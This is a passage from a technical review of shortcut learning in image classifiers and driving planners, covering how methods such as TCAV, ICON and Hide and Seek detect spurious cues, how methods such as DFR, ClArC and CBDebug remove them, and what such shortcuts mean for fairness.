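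Spurious correlations are also harder to identify in driving. Most planners learn by imitating recorded human drivers, and the recordings show what the drivers did but not why. When a truck hides a traffic light, cars stopped ahead are good evidence that the light is red. A row of parked cars shows where the road goes, even if the planner's car could not collide with any of them. A planner that used only the direct causes of drivers' actions might therefore drive worse.

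In CADET, Guo and colleagues hid the objects that the audit had flagged. The average distance between SparseDrive's path and the human driver's rose from 0.89 m to 0.96 m, and the collision rate rose from 0% to 0.08%. They argue that this distance is too insensitive to show a change in what the planner relies on. But both measures became slightly worse, so some of the flagged objects may have been useful. The planner needs to stop relying on such objects only in situations where the correlation fails, which are rare in recordings of ordinary driving.

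The usual open-loop scores are also a poor guide to how safely a planner drives. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the score depends on how close that path is to the one the human took. The planner's mistakes never change what happens next. The planner also receives its own speed and direction, and continuing as before is usually close to what the human did. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which scores on nuScenes hardly changed when the planner received no information about its surroundings. A shortcut could therefore cause an accident on the road without changing the score.

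Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, describe how a fault can even improve such scores. They studied vision-language models, which answer in text about images or video, and trained some of them to write out "what if" reasoning before choosing an action. Earlier researchers had reported that this training improves driving scores. In scenes where the human driver moved at least 0.3 m sideways, a model without the reasoning predicted such a movement 17.9% of the time, while a model trained with it did so only 6.0% of the time. Most recorded paths in nuScenes are straight, so a model that hardly ever turns can have a low average error. Oh and Lee suggest that this may explain some of the reported improvements.

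The researchers also used videos of road accidents to test directly what the models relied on. In the footage before the collision, they masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or part of the background, and recorded whether the decision to stop, slow down or keep going changed. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was masked. The models changed theirs between 30% and 55% of the time, whichever of the three was masked. For every model, masking the cause changed the decision at most five percentage points more often than masking an irrelevant object did.

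These were small, general-purpose models adapted to driving, so the result may not apply to planners built for vehicles. The high rate for masked background also suggests that the decisions were unstable to begin with, which could hide some reliance on the cause. Even so, if masking the background changes a model's decision as often as masking the hazard does, the result doesn't show that the model recognises the hazard, even when its written reasoning is convincing.

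## How reliably the methods detect shortcuts known to be present

If an explanation ranks a tennis racket as the most influential object in a street, either the planner has a strange dependence or the explanation is wrong. Researchers can tell which only if they know what the model really uses. They therefore test detection methods on models with a planted shortcut:

1. Add a signal to the training images of one class, such as a hospital tag on young children's X-rays, and train a model on them.
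2. Confirm that the model uses the signal by adding it to new images and counting how often the answer changes.
3. Apply the explanation method and check whether it reveals the signal.
4. Apply the method to a clean model, which never saw the signal in training, and check that it reports nothing.

Step 2 is necessary because a network can ignore a planted shortcut. Without step 4, a method that reported every visible tag would pass, whether or not the model used the tag.

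A method can fail such a test by missing the shortcut, by flagging a signal that the model ignores, or by detecting a real dependence but giving it the wrong name. For example, Abid and colleagues' method returned "mountain" for a dog classifier that relied on snow. A developer who responded by collecting pictures of dogs away from mountains could leave the shortcut in place.

### Suspected and unsuspected signals

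In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran such tests on three types of explanation method to see whether the methods help a person who doesn't know what to look for. They planted three signals: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised ten breeds of dog.

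To confirm that a model *M* used a signal *s* planted in class *j*, they calculated a "spurious score":

$$\text{SC}_{s,j} = P\big(M(x^{+s}) = j \,\mid\, M(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here *x*⁺ˢ is image *x* with the signal added. The score is the share of images outside class *j* that the model assigns to *j* when the signal is added. The researchers counted a model as relying on the signal if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

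The tests covered four kinds of heat map, TCAV, and a ranking of training examples. The ranking estimates how much the model's error on a given test image would change if a particular training image had more weight in training. If the most influential training images for a tagged X-ray also have tags, the model may be relying on the tag.

For heat maps, the researchers measured visual similarity on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The ideal map highlights only the planted signal. These are the ranges across the four kinds of heat map for hand X-rays:

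| Heat maps compared | Better if | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the shortcut and the ideal map, on images with the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Model with the shortcut and normal model, on images without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Model with the shortcut and normal model, on images with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Normal model and the ideal map, on images with the signal | Low | 0.46–0.61 | – |

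The heat maps highlighted the tag when it was present but missed the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag for normal models, which ignored it. For dog breeds, the simplest kind of map was more similar to the ideal map for the normal model (similarity 0.76) than for the model with the shortcut (0.71). A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the tag.

The second row of the table covers someone who doesn't know about the signal and has only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person. The figures alone don't fully support this, because the two models' maps were only weakly similar for three of the four kinds of map (0.35 to 0.39 for the tag). But a person could notice the difference only by comparing the maps with a normal model's, and two normal models may also produce different maps.

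TCAV did better when the researchers already suspected the right signal. It revealed the tag and the stripes when they tested these as concepts, and it gave no false positives for normal models. It did not reliably detect the blur, even when they tested for it. When the only concepts they tested were six parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, the scores did not differ significantly between normal models and models with a shortcut, and nothing in the scores indicated that an important concept was missing.

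The ranking of training examples responded to all three signals, including the blur, but only when the test image contained the signal. The ranking could also be falsely reassuring, because models with a shortcut scored higher on a common check of such rankings, the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's true class.

### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

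| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the classifier with the shortcut. People who had the warning but no explanation still gave it a 4. Without the warning, heat maps and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have made people slightly more doubtful, but a rating of 3 would hardly stop a deployment.

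Counterfactual images may help more with unsuspected shortcuts. In OCTET's user study, most participants who saw these images noticed the left-lane fault without a hint about cars on the left.

### What methods that propose their own concepts solve

The main objection in Adebayo and colleagues' study is that the user has to suspect a shortcut before finding it. This largely no longer applies when a method generates its own concepts. GIFT, for example, generated the concept of dense traffic in the left lane without anyone specifying it beforehand.

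Methods that propose concepts automatically may not propose the one that matches the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues examined an early method that divides images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. Its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. CRAFT avoids this step by cutting images into fixed patches. A blurred background fills whole patches, so factorization could in principle give blur its own concept vector, but a small tag would share its patch with part of the hand.

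Another of their objections still applies to most newer methods, which can find a signal only if it appears somewhere in the material they use. If none of an auditor's X-rays has a tag, no patch can show one, and an image generator trained on those X-rays has no examples of tags to learn from. False alarms also remain a problem. Vitry and colleagues' ranking flagged one or two concepts even in networks without the planted shortcut.

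*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Both studies compare explanations of models with and without a shortcut. This is a fair way to evaluate explanation methods, but an auditor usually has only one model and no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

### Encoding a concept without relying on it

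Many false alarms happen because a network can encode a concept that it doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for a bone's shape and one for a tag, and the rest of the network computes 3 × shape + 0 × tag. A probe on this layer can detect the tag perfectly, although removing the tag would never change the answer. Ordinary training doesn't push the layer to erase the tag, because a weight of zero already keeps it from affecting the answer.

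In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) applied automatic concept discovery to a network with a shortcut, then looked for the same concepts in a network trained without the biased data. The concepts were still separable and occupied coherent regions of the image. They also predicted the label again when the researchers restored the biased distribution. So neither a concept's presence in a network nor its correlation with the label in the test images proves that the network relies on it. To test reliance, the researchers weakened the regions that carried the shortcut, which changed the predictions.

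Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, measured how large the resulting false alarms can be. Their method, ICON, takes the variance of a layer's activations, meaning how much they differ from image to image, and divides it among a list of concepts and the label:

$$\sum_{k} \text{share}(c_k) + \text{share}(\text{label}) + \text{unexplained} = 1$$

Unlike probes, which examine one concept at a time, ICON analyzes all the concepts together. When two concepts overlap, it assigns their shared variance to the one that contributes more, so a concept that merely accompanies another is assigned little or no variance.

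The researchers trained ten skin-cancer classifiers, each with a picture of a microscope lens inserted into a different share of the melanoma images, from 0% to 90%. As that share increased, ICON's score for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. The classifier trained without the lens still encoded it in the early layers, because it was visible in the test images, but not in the later layers. In a classifier trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images, it remained prominent through to the output.

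They then explained the clean classifier using nine sets of images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The classifier was the same each time, so the correct score was always zero. The probe's score rose with the correlation, reaching 12% of the total importance, while ICON's stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

A similar test wrongly flagged a concept as a shortcut. The researchers took a classifier that relied on the lens and added a timestamp, which no training image had contained, to many of the images with a lens. The timestamp's score varied between 0.5% and 11% with ordinary concept activation vectors, the kind TCAV uses, while ICON's score again stayed below 1%.

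ICON's rule for shared variance may also cause it to miss a shortcut that almost always accompanies the label or a stronger shortcut, because it may credit the shortcut's effect to them. The method also detects only correlations, and Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with other tests. It does address one of the problems that Adebayo and colleagues found with TCAV, because a large share of unexplained variance is a sign that the list of concepts may be incomplete. In a model that estimates age from brain scans, 30 concepts and the person's actual age left about 22% of the output's variance unexplained. The unexplained variance could come from an unlisted concept or a relation that ICON's linear formula can't capture.

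### Tracking growing use of a shortcut

Hiding a concept and observing the output tests reliance more directly. *Hide and Seek*, by Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), does this without access to the classifier's internals. For a concept such as "smiling", a model that links images with text finds the 50 photographs that best match the phrase. It also identifies the patches within each photograph that match unusually well, typically about 7% of them, and the method covers these. If *M*(*x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to a class and *x̃* is the covered photograph, then

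$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mean of } \big[M(x) - M(\tilde{x})\big]}{\text{standard deviation of } \big[M(x) - M(\tilde{x})\big]}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation lowers the scores of concepts with erratic effects.

In the main test, Tokas and colleagues computed reference scores by covering each concept with masks from an annotated version of CelebA. For a ResNet-18, the rank correlation with these scores was 0.62 for Hide and Seek and 0.32 for TCAV. It was at most 0.21 for three versions of PCBM, a method that trains a simple concept-based model to imitate the classifier and then reads the simple model's weights. This comparison favours Hide and Seek because that method also covers parts of the image. The team recognised this problem and added a test with a planted shortcut.

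The researchers added a coloured block to the training images, in a fixed position and with one colour per class. They varied the share of images with a block from 0% to 100% in steps of 10% and trained a classifier on each version. As the share grew, accuracy on images without blocks fell further below accuracy on images with them. The researchers also averaged the absolute scores of 26 ordinary CelebA attributes. A classifier that relies more on the block should rely less on the face, so this average should fall as the accuracy gap widens. In the table, 1 means the average fell exactly in step with the widening gap, and a negative value means it tended to rise as the gap widened.

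| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff (objects and scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| PCBM with CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM with ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |

Only Hide and Seek tracked the shortcut on both datasets. On CelebA alone, its lead over the best PCBM version could easily be due to chance, since each correlation is based on just 11 classifiers.

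Hide and Seek never identified the block itself, because the block was not among the 26 concepts. Its scores showed that the classifiers were relying less on facial attributes, but they didn't show what had replaced them. Someone with a single classifier couldn't see even this trend, because they would have no clean version to compare it with. A classifier that had learned little about faces might also have low scores.

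Hide and Seek can't test lighting or other properties that have no specific location in the image. Covering a mouth hides lipstick as well as a smile, so a high score for "smiling" may reflect the classifier's dependence on lipstick.

### When a cue has already spread through the network

Hide and Seek covers the concept in the image. Other tests remove it inside the network, where the timing of the removal matters. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, found that an image classifier can keep using a visual cue after the cue's activations have been removed from the place where it first appeared.

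They run the classifier on two versions of an image, one with the cue and one without. At a chosen layer *l*, they take the first run and replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the second. They then let the remaining layers finish. Let *z*(*x*) be the original score of the predicted class, *z*(*x*⁻) the score without the cue, and *z_l* the score after the replacement. The share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes is

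$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x^{-})}$$

Suppose a classifier gives "waterbird" a score of 8 with water in the background and 3 without it. If replacing the background's activations in an early layer lowers the score to 3.5, then *W* = (8 − 3.5) / (8 − 3) = 0.9. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers it only to 7.5, *W* is 0.1. The classifier relies on the water just as much in both cases, but by the late layer the information has spread to other positions, including the bird's.

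Wang and Lu call a cue locked in once *W* stays at or below 0.2 for at least three consecutive layers. They tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and an accompanying object are both planted shortcuts. Lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of the cases where the cue had a clear effect, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

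Some of this follows from the networks' architecture. A vision transformer usually takes its answer from a separate summary token, which Wang and Lu never replaced. In that case, changing only the image patches after the last layer can't affect the answer. The ResNet-50 results are more informative because that network averages all positions at the end, so the replaced ones still affect the answer.

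Tests that remove something from one place inside a network can underestimate how much the classifier relies on it. CADET, which switches off one object's activations at a time, would underrate an object if other activations already carried information about it. Tests that edit the image before the classifier sees it, such as GIFT's, avoid this problem because every layer works from the edited image.

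Image editing is limited by the quality of the edit. Wang and Lu compared the classifier's predictions with those for properly constructed images without the cue, using a distance where 0 means no difference. After an image editor removed the cue, the distance was still 0.36 on Waterbirds, down from 0.89 for the unedited images, and 0.41 on UrbanCars, down from 0.92.

### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

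Planted shortcuts are usually much stronger than natural ones. Adebayo and colleagues required a signal to change the answer in more than 85% of eligible images and excluded models with scores between 0.1 and 0.85. In GIFT's test of an age classifier, glasses, the most influential attribute, determined the answer for 16% of faces. The two measures aren't identical, but glasses would probably fall in the range that Adebayo and colleagues excluded.

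*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that a network's reliance on a feature depends on both how well the feature predicts the label and how available it is to the network. A coloured block in a fixed corner is highly available, so a method that detects it may not detect a slight difference in skin texture that predicts the label equally well.

When a shortcut occurs naturally and isn't known in advance, retraining can partly test an explanation of what the model uses. Rane and colleagues examined a model that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. ICON indicated that the model mainly used sex, while a probe also highlighted several health-related concepts. When the researchers retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's explanation, but the balanced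 data were only part of the original set, and training on less data can also reduce accuracy.

Combined shortcuts are even harder to detect. When either of two cues is enough for the answer, like the two red lights in a street scene, a removal test may miss both, because removing one leaves the other in place. UrbanCars contains two shortcuts, but Wang and Lu traced each one separately. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias* (2026) adds that the relevant cues may vary from image to image, and averaging over all images can then make each cue look unimportant.

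Rane and colleagues tested the methods on simulated images in which two shortcuts and one genuine signal together influenced the label. They knew the true importance of every concept and gave the methods up to 100 candidate concepts. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the true importances) to 1 (complete disagreement), ICON's error was 0.22 in the last layer before the output and 0.34 in the layer before that. The best of the seven other methods had errors of 0.39 and 0.52.

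## Removing a shortcut once it has been found

Suppose an audit shows that a blond-hair classifier uses a male face as evidence for "not blond". Its developers can change the training images, change the training objective, retrain only the last layer, or leave the network unchanged and edit its activations each time it runs. These options require different amounts of labelled data and computing, and each can go wrong.

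### Where to intervene

The most direct remedy is to collect more photographs of blond men, which weakens the correlation between hair color and gender. If no more are available, developers can discard images until all groups are the same size. CelebA has 1,387 blond men, so this would leave 5,548 training images, about 3% of the original set.

Training on new images can also remove a shortcut. Delzer and Bender describe counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which edits each image to change the classifier's answer and asks an expert to judge the result. If the classifier now answers "blond" but the expert sees dark hair, the edit changed only a shortcut. The method then adds the edited image to the training set with the label "not blond" and continues training. This can work even if the original images contain no exceptions to the correlation, but the expert has to judge every edit.

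Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues developed, keeps the images and changes the training objective. It gives more weight to groups on which the network has made larger errors. It needs a group label for every training image, and strong limits on the size of the network's weights to stop it from memorising the few blond men. Another method, RR-ClArC, fine-tunes the network with a penalty:

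$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla h(a) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Here *v* is a concept vector for the shortcut, and the expression in brackets is the directional derivative from TCAV. The penalty is zero when a small step along *v* leaves the score unchanged. The method requires only enough labelled images to estimate *v*, but λ is hard to set. Delzer and Bender searched values from 0.1 to 10 million.

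Deep feature reweighting (DFR) freezes all of the network except the last layer, which it retrains on a small balanced set of images. It works if the network already encodes hair colour well but gives gender too much weight. Retraining takes minutes, but the balanced images should be ones the network wasn't trained on before.

P-ClArC edits the activations. It inserts a step between two layers that replaces each image's position along *v* with the average position of images without the shortcut:

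$$a' = a - \big[v \cdot (a - \bar{a}_0)\big]\, v$$

Here *ā*₀ is the average activation of those images, and *v* has length 1. Computing *v* takes seconds, and in Delzer and Bender's experiments the fine-tuning that followed took a minute or two. The step changes every image in the same way, so it also removes useful evidence that lies along *v*.

### Correcting a network with eight exceptions

Delzer and Bender compared these five methods on nine tests. The shortcuts included a watermark on smiling faces, gender in a classifier of blond hair, and the tint that different hospitals' equipment gives to tissue images. Eight of the tests used 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each rare group. The ninth used medical images, with at least 93 training examples per group. The table shows average worst-group accuracy when every method that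 needs group labels had correct ones.

| Method | What it changes | All nine tests | The two blond-hair tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 22.3% | 39.4% |
| DFR | Last layer | 35.8% | 38.8% |
| P-ClArC | Activations | 47.9% | 47.3% |
| Group DRO | Training objective | 48.4% | 41.2% |
| RR-ClArC | Training objective | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| CFKD | Training images | 63.4% | 60.0% |

CFKD also had the highest accuracy averaged over groups in six of the nine tests. But Bender helped to develop it, and the "expert" was a second network trained on balanced data. In most of the tests, a person in that role would have had to judge about 4,000 edited images, four for each original. On one set of tissue images, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

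DFR did badly partly because of the set-up. In eight tests it retrained on 32 images that the network had already seen, and in most cases already classified perfectly, so there was little to learn from them. Vitry and colleagues cite figures for DFR with larger balanced sets, where it reaches a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. It is probably the method to try first for anyone with a few hundred labelled exceptions.

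With two validation images per rare group, it was also hard to tell which version of a correction was best. For P-ClArC on one of the blond-hair tests, inserting the step after the first layer scored best on the validation images, but inserting it after the sixth gave the best results on the test set. The researchers could not obtain the group labels automatically either. Clustering heat maps produced no usable labels for gender and often sorted the faces by background colour.

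### Suppressing concepts in a frozen network

Vitry and colleagues' correction needs neither group labels nor retraining. It starts from the concepts that their ranking flags because correcting the classifier's mistakes tends to switch them on or off. If *B* is the set of flagged concepts, *w_k* the vector for concept *k* and *u_k* its amount in an image, the method subtracts these concepts and restores the activations to their original length:

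$$a' = a - \sum_{k \in B} u_k w_k, \qquad a'' = a'\, \frac{\|a\|}{\|a'\|}$$

The upper part of the network then classifies *a''* as usual. As a control, the researchers suppressed the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

| Dataset | Suppressed concepts | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | None | 82.1% | 45.9% |
| Waterbirds | Flagged | 86.4% | 63.8% |
| Waterbirds | Random | 84.8% | 43.7% |
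| CelebA | None | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| CelebA | Flagged | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| CelebA | Random | 94.1% | 45.4% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. Overall accuracy also rose on Waterbirds, but it fell by 0.4 points on CelebA, which is about 80 more errors in the test set. If CelebA's worst group was blond men, as it usually is, the corrected classifier labeled about 19 more of the test set's 180 blond men correctly. Whether that gain justifies the additional errors depends on what the classifier is used for.

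The random control supports the choice of concepts on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the control's results varied by about 18 points between runs, so the comparison is much less certain. Both corrected networks remain far behind retrained ones. The methods that Vitry and colleagues cite reach 87% to 93% on Waterbirds and 81% to 89% on CelebA, although they use group labels and, for Waterbirds, a larger network.

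Suppression can remove useful evidence along with the shortcut. On Colored MNIST, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used to find the concepts. Random suppression lowered accuracy even further, so the ranking had identified something related to colour. The researchers suspect that the concept vectors also carried information about the digits' shapes. In networks that had never learned the colour shortcut, suppressing the concepts that the ranking wrongly flagged lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%.

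Developers can detect this damage by testing the corrected network on images where the shortcut doesn't help. For instance, gender can't help a network tell blond women from dark-haired women. If the network does this worse after the correction, the correction has probably removed evidence about hair.

### When a second shortcut takes the place of the first

In some networks a person can simply delete an unwanted concept. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for a list of concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "forest", and then combines the scores into an answer. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, had people mark the unwanted concepts and then retrained the model with a method called CBDebug:

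1. Score every training image for the marked concepts. This replaces labelling the images by hand.
2. Make a copy of the data in which the class labels are shuffled, so that they no longer correlate with the marked concepts.
3. Train a small classifier to estimate the probability η that a pair of concept scores and class label comes from the shuffled copy. Give each image the weight η / (1 − η).
4. Paste or blend pictures of the marked concepts into images with low weights, keep their labels, and retrain.

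Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, half the backgrounds are water, and bird and background match in 95% of images. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled copy, so each image of them gets a weight of 25 / 47.5, or about 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real data and 25% of the copy, so each image gets a weight of 10. The two groups then have equal total weight in training.

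Six computer science graduate students each marked concepts in two kinds of model. One kind learns its concepts as image patches, and the other uses a list of words. The tasks were Waterbirds and MetaShift, in which the model has to tell cats from dogs and the shortcut is an indoor or outdoor setting. These are the average worst-group accuracies:

| Treatment | Patches, Waterbirds | Patches, MetaShift | Words, Waterbirds | Words, MetaShift |
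|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removal and CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug did best in every column, but its largest gain, for words on Waterbirds, varied by about 16 points between sessions. The study tested correcting shortcuts more than finding them, because the instructions explained what shortcuts are and the researchers had put likely ones on the word list. Even so, two people marking the same Waterbirds model agreed on only 51% of the words, compared with 98% of the patches.

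For CelebA, a language model, rather than a person, marked the concepts. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Removal alone left average accuracy at 19.9%, because the remaining weights had been useful only in combination with the removed concepts.

After ordinary retraining, the word-based model used new background concepts in place of the removed ones, because backgrounds still helped predict the class in the training images. Before any correction, "forest" and "tree" were among its top five concepts for landbirds. After removal and ordinary retraining, both were gone, but "bamboo" had joined the list, and "water" had become a top concept for waterbirds. After CBDebug, the top five concepts for both classes described only the birds.

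The retrained model might have passed a test that added forests to pictures and removed them. To catch a substitute shortcut, developers have to search the retrained model from the beginning, with new counterfactual images or newly discovered concepts, as well as recheck the old shortcut.

### Training a network to ignore a named concept

Reweighting needs at least a few training images in which the shortcut and the label disagree. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) builds a version of Waterbirds with no such images, placing every training waterbird on water and every landbird on land. The background then predicts the training labels as well as the bird does.

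The researchers supplied that reason through the network's activations. They pasted 64 other birds onto both backgrounds, making 128 images, and used the average difference in activations between the two backgrounds as the concept vector *v* for "background". They then fine-tuned DINOv2, a large pretrained vision transformer, with a penalty for relying on *v*. One version of the penalty was the squared derivative that RR-ClArC uses. Others measured how much removing the background component, or swapping it with another image's, changed the score. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% after ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties. The penalties required only those 128 images and no additional bird labels.

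When the researchers kept *v* fixed, the network gradually began to encode the background in a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. They therefore recomputed *v* during training, typically every 100 steps. In one experiment, recomputing it often enough raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

The same shortcut can therefore return in another direction, where a probe trained before the correction may miss it. A new probe can find it, but detecting a shortcut doesn't show that the network relies on it. With the plain derivative penalty, even the original probe detected the background almost perfectly in a network that had largely stopped using it. Comparing the network's predictions for the same bird on both backgrounds tests reliance directly.

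Such pairs are easy to produce for Waterbirds, but for gender they would have to come from an image generator. The penalty would then also train the network to ignore any side effects of the edits, such as changed hair.

### When only the explanation improves

Some developers instead mark the image region the network should use and train it to produce heat maps that match. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus λ times a measure of disagreement between the heat map and the marked region. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested whether this changes a network's decisions as well as its heat maps.

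Researchers pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. Some networks were trained to keep the highlighted areas of their heat maps within the approved region, which was the outline of the garment. Others were trained without this constraint, but their training data also included copies of the images with everything except the garment masked.

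Training on heat maps increased the share of heat inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average. On test images where the shortcut was random, it raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on the masked copies raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heat maps less. The researchers chose the strength λ that gave the best accuracy on the random-shortcut images, so these accuracy gains are more likely to be too high than too low.

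The heat maps in training came from the network's gradients, which describe how it responds to tiny changes in the pixels. A network can change that response and still react the same way to a whole coloured square. Masking removes the square from the training image, so the network has to use the garment. Masking worked less well for the tint because the tint also covers the garment, and gender in a face is hard to mask for the same reason.

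A better heat map is therefore poor evidence of a successful correction. Dembinsky and colleagues used two more informative tests. The first assigns the shortcut at random and measures accuracy. The second shows the network the garment alone and the shortcut alone, and subtracts the second accuracy from the first:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{garment only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

With ten kinds of clothing, guessing is right 10% of the time. A network that scores far above this on images containing only the shortcut can still use it, even if its heat maps now look convincing. Such images are unusual, though, so accuracy when shortcuts are assigned at random is a better guide to how the network will behave on ordinary pictures.

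### Retraining a driving planner

Motzkus and Bernhard switched off features in a trained planner without retraining it. *CausalVAD*, by Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), changes the planner's design and trains it from scratch. Their example is a planner that learns to slow down at junctions because other cars in the training recordings mostly brake there. It might then slow down at empty junctions and react too late when a car brakes elsewhere.

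The method builds on a formula from causal inference called backdoor adjustment. If *S* is what the planner observes, *Y* its decision and *Z* the context that influences both, then

$$P(Y \mid \text{do}(S = s)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid S = s, Z = z)\, P(Z = z)$$

The "do" means setting *S* to *s* instead of observing it. In an invented example, when a car ahead brakes, drivers slow down 90% of the time at junctions and 50% of the time elsewhere. If 80% of the braking happens at junctions, drivers slow down in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the recorded cases. But if junctions make up only 20% of all scenes, the formula gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, because it weights junctions by their share of all scenes instead of their share of the braking.

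A planner has no list of contexts, so Tang and colleagues approximate one. They run an existing planner, VAD, over all the training recordings, collect its activations for objects, map elements and moving road users, and group these into clusters. They then add modules to VAD that estimate which part of one kind of activation can be predicted from the clusters of another, and subtract a learned share of that part. For example, the modules subtract from the activations for moving cars some of what can be predicted from the map.

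Tang and colleagues report more accurate and safer planning than earlier methods on nuScenes, and better results in scenes with biased or noisy data. These results don't show that the model has stopped using the junction shortcut, because the clusters have no names and nobody chose which correlation to remove. The subtraction could also discard useful evidence, since a junction is often a good reason to slow down. Researchers could test for the shortcut directly with scenes of empty junctions where the car has priority and scenes of cars braking suddenly on a straight road.

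## What shortcuts mean for fairness and for deployment

Whether a shortcut is worth the cost of removing depends on who suffers from its errors. Suppose a shop installs a face classifier at its self-service tills, and customers whom it labels "adult" can buy alcohol without showing identification. A shortcut involving glasses could then do harm in four steps:

1. In the training photographs, most adults wear glasses and most teenagers don't.
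2. The classifier learns to use glasses as evidence that someone is an adult.
3. Its errors fall mainly on people who break the pattern, namely adults without glasses and teenagers with them.
4. The till acts on the errors, so the adults have to wait for an assistant and the teenagers can buy alcohol.

If any step fails, there is little or no harm. A classifier may not use a correlation, as apparently happened with "male" and "big nose" in one trained on CelebA. If nearly all the shop's customers fit the pattern, the classifier makes few errors, and an assistant who looks at every customer can correct those. In a program that sorts holiday photographs, the same errors would hardly matter. But the harm can grow if the shop later retrains the classifier on the till's decisions, because teenagers with glasses then enter the training data labelled as adults and the correlation gets stronger.

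In driving, a shortcut may harm people who have nothing to do with the correlation behind it. A car that won't turn right because there is traffic on its left mostly delays its own passengers, but it may also surprise the driver behind.

### Equal error rates and equal selection rates

Most fairness measures apply to the third step. They compare a classifier's answers across groups of people, whatever the reasons for those answers. Let *Y* be 1 if a customer really is an adult, *Ŷ* be 1 if the classifier answers "adult", and *G* be the customer's group. A classifier has equal selection rates if it gives the favourable answer to the same share of every group:

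$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = A) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = B)$$

It has equal error rates if it wrongly rejects the same share of each group's adults and wrongly accepts the same share of each group's teenagers:

$$P(\hat{Y} \neq y \mid Y = y,\, G = A) = P(\hat{Y} \neq y \mid Y = y,\, G = B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Neither measure reliably shows whether the classifier uses a shortcut. In this invented example, each group has 50 adults and 50 teenagers. One classifier uses only glasses, and the other uses only signs of age in the face.

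| Classifier and group | Adults accepted | Teenagers accepted | Selection rate | Adults wrongly rejected | Teenagers wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, group A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Glasses, group B | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
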